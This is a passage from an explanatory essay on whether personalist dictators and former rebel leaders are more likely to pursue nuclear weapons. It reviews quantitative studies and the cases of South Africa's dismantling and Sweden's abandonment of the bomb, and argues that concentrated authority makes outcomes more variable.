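| Years with a weapons programme, personalist regimes | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Years with a weapons programme, other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of having a programme, with controls | 5 to 11 times higher | 6 to 26 times higher |
| Chance of starting a programme in a given year | 2.5 to 3 times higher | 2.4 to 3.2 times higher |

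The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The effect appears in every version and remains when Way and Weeks drop North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya, but its size varies a great deal. The odds fall by half or more when they add income to the model, mainly because the income data end around 2000, which removes the later years of Libya and North Korea. Since a few countries can change the estimate that much, the exact multiple means little. The last row is the best guide to decisions because it counts a slow programme only once, but it rests on 17 programme starts by one set of dates and 15 by the other, and some of those results miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

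Other dictatorships, such as juntas and party states, did not differ significantly from democracies. The published article, *Making It Personal* (2014), keeps the main conclusion that personalist leaders are especially likely to find nuclear weapons attractive.

Even so, personalist regimes had no nuclear weapons programme in at least 93 per cent of their years. Most were too poor to try, which is hardly restraint. Others tried and failed, including Libya, which pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003 by Singh and Way's dates. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, writes in CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that some dictators succeeded, some came close and others "failed spectacularly". A ruler who has weakened every institution around him may have none left that can build a bomb.

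Later work has made researchers more cautious about such models. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested many of the variables that scholars had proposed and found that few explained or predicted nuclear programmes well. Because there have been so few programmes, a model can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

### Leaders who had been rebels

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied leaders' lives before they took office. Their data cover 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000. They expected former rebels to prize independence, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk. They counted as a rebel anyone who had tried to bring down a government, with or without violence, so the category includes Mao, Castro, Nehru and Charles de Gaulle.

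In their main model, a former rebel has nearly a 25 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 per cent for an otherwise identical leader. These figures are for a leader who has just taken office, when the estimated risk is highest. The raw difference is smaller. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing the bomb in 8.4 per cent of their years in office, and other leaders in 2.2 per cent.

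Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the effect of rebel leaders on bomb programmes remained when they controlled for recent civil war, coups and type of government, and when they compared leaders of the same country with one another. These checks address the possibility that violent politics produces both rebel leaders and bomb programmes. When they added personalist regimes to the model, the rebel effect stayed strong, while the personalist effect was weaker and only marginally significant. This suggests that Way and Weeks's finding partly reflects who becomes a dictator, not only the power a dictator has.

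The list of 41 leaders who pursued the bomb gives reason for caution. It includes 29 former rebels, but 14 of them led France or Yugoslavia, where politicians of that generation had often resisted the German occupation, and most of the 14 inherited a programme that a predecessor had begun. The result does hold without the French leaders, and also when the analysis is limited to the start of programmes. The model still overstates some risks. It gives West Germany a 28 per cent chance of having a weapons programme in 1974 under Helmut Schmidt, who had no rebel past, and a 76 per cent chance if a former rebel had been in power. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) present a rebel past as one warning sign among several.

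Several of these rebels, including David Ben-Gurion in Israel, led democracies. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that nuclear programmes are unusually secret even in democracies, which gives leaders more discretion. In January 1947 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a small committee of ministers approved building an atomic bomb without telling Parliament or the full cabinet. A country's type of government is therefore only a rough measure of how concentrated its nuclear decisions are.

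### What changes when a leader dies

Countries often change leaders because of something else, such as an economic crisis, which makes it hard to tell whether the leaders themselves matter. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths is unrelated to politics or the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders since 1945, Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths with usable data on economic growth. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the year of death with the five years after, and tested whether the change was larger than that country's usual ups and downs.

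Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. The estimate rises to 2.1 points in autocracies, while they could not detect an effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest in those with no legislature and no political parties.

The average change in growth after all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. Growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after autocrats died, but this is statistically indistinguishable from the small fall after democratic leaders died. China grew much faster after Mao's death, but the other changes were as likely to be for the worse as for the better. A dictator's death makes a change of course more likely, but it does not show what direction the change will take.

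Jones and Olken's test may miss some effects of leaders, because growth will not change much when a dictator's successor resembles him, even if leaders matter a great deal. The test also measures economic growth, which is very different from weapons policy. Jones and Olken checked wars too and found nothing unusual after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed a real effect.

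*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) took up the harder problem of identifying which leaders are good for growth. It estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Leaders can still matter as a group, even if nobody can reliably identify the good ones after they have left office. Anyone who wants to concentrate power in a leader who will use it well has to identify that leader in advance, which is harder still.

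### The states that stopped

The studies of nuclear weapons measure who pursued the bomb. Their main tests drop a state from the data once it has one, so they miss leaders who give up finished weapons. Research on states that reversed their nuclear programs helps to fill this gap.

By Singh and Way's dates, which Way and Weeks reprint, 25 states have at least explored nuclear weapons. Ten built them, and all but two of the others, Algeria and Iran, had stopped. Those that stopped included democracies, such as Australia, Sweden and Switzerland, and states that were dictatorships when they stopped, such as Egypt, Libya and Taiwan. Not all of them chose freely, since the United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea, and Iraq gave up its programme after losing a war. The count gives little support to the idea that only strong leaders can end a nuclear weapons programme.

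In *Never Say Never Again* (2003), Ariel Levite, a former Israeli official, counted nearly 20 states that had gone through nuclear reversal, which he defined as a government's decision to slow or stop an officially approved weapons programme. Many did not renounce the bomb outright but kept the reactors, materials and expertise to build one fairly quickly, which he called hedging. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, in *The Little-Known Story of Deproliferation* (2010), emphasised the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Interest in the bomb was spreading before the treaty, and afterwards more states gave up than started. Levite's hedgers and Müller and Schmidt's treaty members mostly moved away from the bomb gradually, without a single order to stop.

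Jacques Hymans puts more weight on individuals. In *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, he asks why any states have nuclear weapons, while most scholars ask why so few do. He sees building the bomb as a step with unpredictable consequences that most leaders would rather avoid. The leaders who want it, he argues, combine fear of a foreign enemy with great pride in their own nation, and he calls them oppositional nationalists. His evidence comes from four countries, France, India, Argentina and Australia, which is a narrow base for such a broad theory. If he is right, restraint is the norm, and it takes an unusual leader to end it.

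### South Africa and Sweden

South Africa and Sweden both ended their nuclear weapons programs permanently, South Africa by a president's secret order and Sweden through two decades of debate.

A small circle around the prime ministers John Vorster and P. W. Botha built South Africa's bombs. The programme produced six complete weapons and part of a seventh during the 1980s. Parliament and most of the cabinet did not know about them. Botha's government hoped that revealing a bomb in an emergency would frighten Western powers into coming to its aid.

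F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon asked officials to plan how to destroy the country's nuclear weapons. He gave the written order in February 1990, the month he released Nelson Mandela from prison. Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. He said they no longer served a purpose because the Cold War had ended and Cuban troops had left Angola. Many people suspect that he also did not want to leave them to a government led by Mandela's party, the African National Congress.

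De Klerk's power to decide alone made the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons quick and kept it secret, but a wider body might well have agreed to it. The threat had gone, his party had a majority, and the African National Congress wanted a continent without nuclear weapons. The same power had allowed his predecessors to build the bombs without asking anyone. Mandela's government kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the decision remained in force after de Klerk left the presidency and apartheid ended.

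Swedish military scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander of the armed forces publicly asked for them. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first inclined to agree, but his Social Democratic Party was split. Its women's organisation came out against the bomb, and his foreign minister also opposed it. Erlander did not force a decision. In 1958 parliament agreed to pay only for research into protection against nuclear attack, and the government put off deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, saying it wanted to keep its freedom of action.

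Under that label, Swedish scientists worked out much of what they would have needed to design a bomb, much as Nixon's order let American scientists study offensive agents for defensive purposes. The two sets of dates that Way and Weeks use therefore disagree about Sweden. Jo and Gartzke record a weapons programme from 1946 to 1969, while Singh and Way record only an exploration. The delay also gave public opinion time to change. Supporters of a Swedish bomb slightly outnumbered opponents in the late 1950s, but within a decade most Swedes were against it. The armed forces also realised that a bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

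In Sweden and South Africa, the starting point mattered as much as the form of government. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, and it stayed that way because its divided politicians failed to agree. South Africa already had six, so disarming required a decision, which de Klerk could make without persuading anyone who might have objected. Both outcomes fit Tsebelis's theory of veto players.

### More variation, in both directions

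Where few people can check a leader, policy follows that leader's wishes more closely. Because leaders differ, concentrated authority should produce both more sudden renunciations and more secret weapons programmes than divided authority does, without necessarily making restraint more likely. Jones and Olken found that economic growth varied more under concentrated authority but was no higher or lower on average. Concentrated authority does seem to make states more likely to build nuclear weapons, at least under the most personal dictatorships.

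With some technologies, more variation in leaders' decisions can do harm because the good surprises do not cancel out the bad ones. Suppose ten states could each build a dangerous technology, and their advisers all recommend against it. If checks are strong and each government ignores the advice 2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one builds the technology is about 18 per cent. If each leader decides alone and ignores the advice 10 per cent of the time, the chance is about 65 per cent. An equal number of unusually cautious leaders would not help, because their states were not going to build it anyway.

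If the advisers want to go ahead, an unusually cautious leader can stop one state's programme, as Carter did when he delayed the neutron bomb, but nine others may continue. One leader's caution is enough only where that leader controls the field. Restraint then depends on a single person's judgement, which Easterly and Pennings's evidence suggests is very hard to assess.
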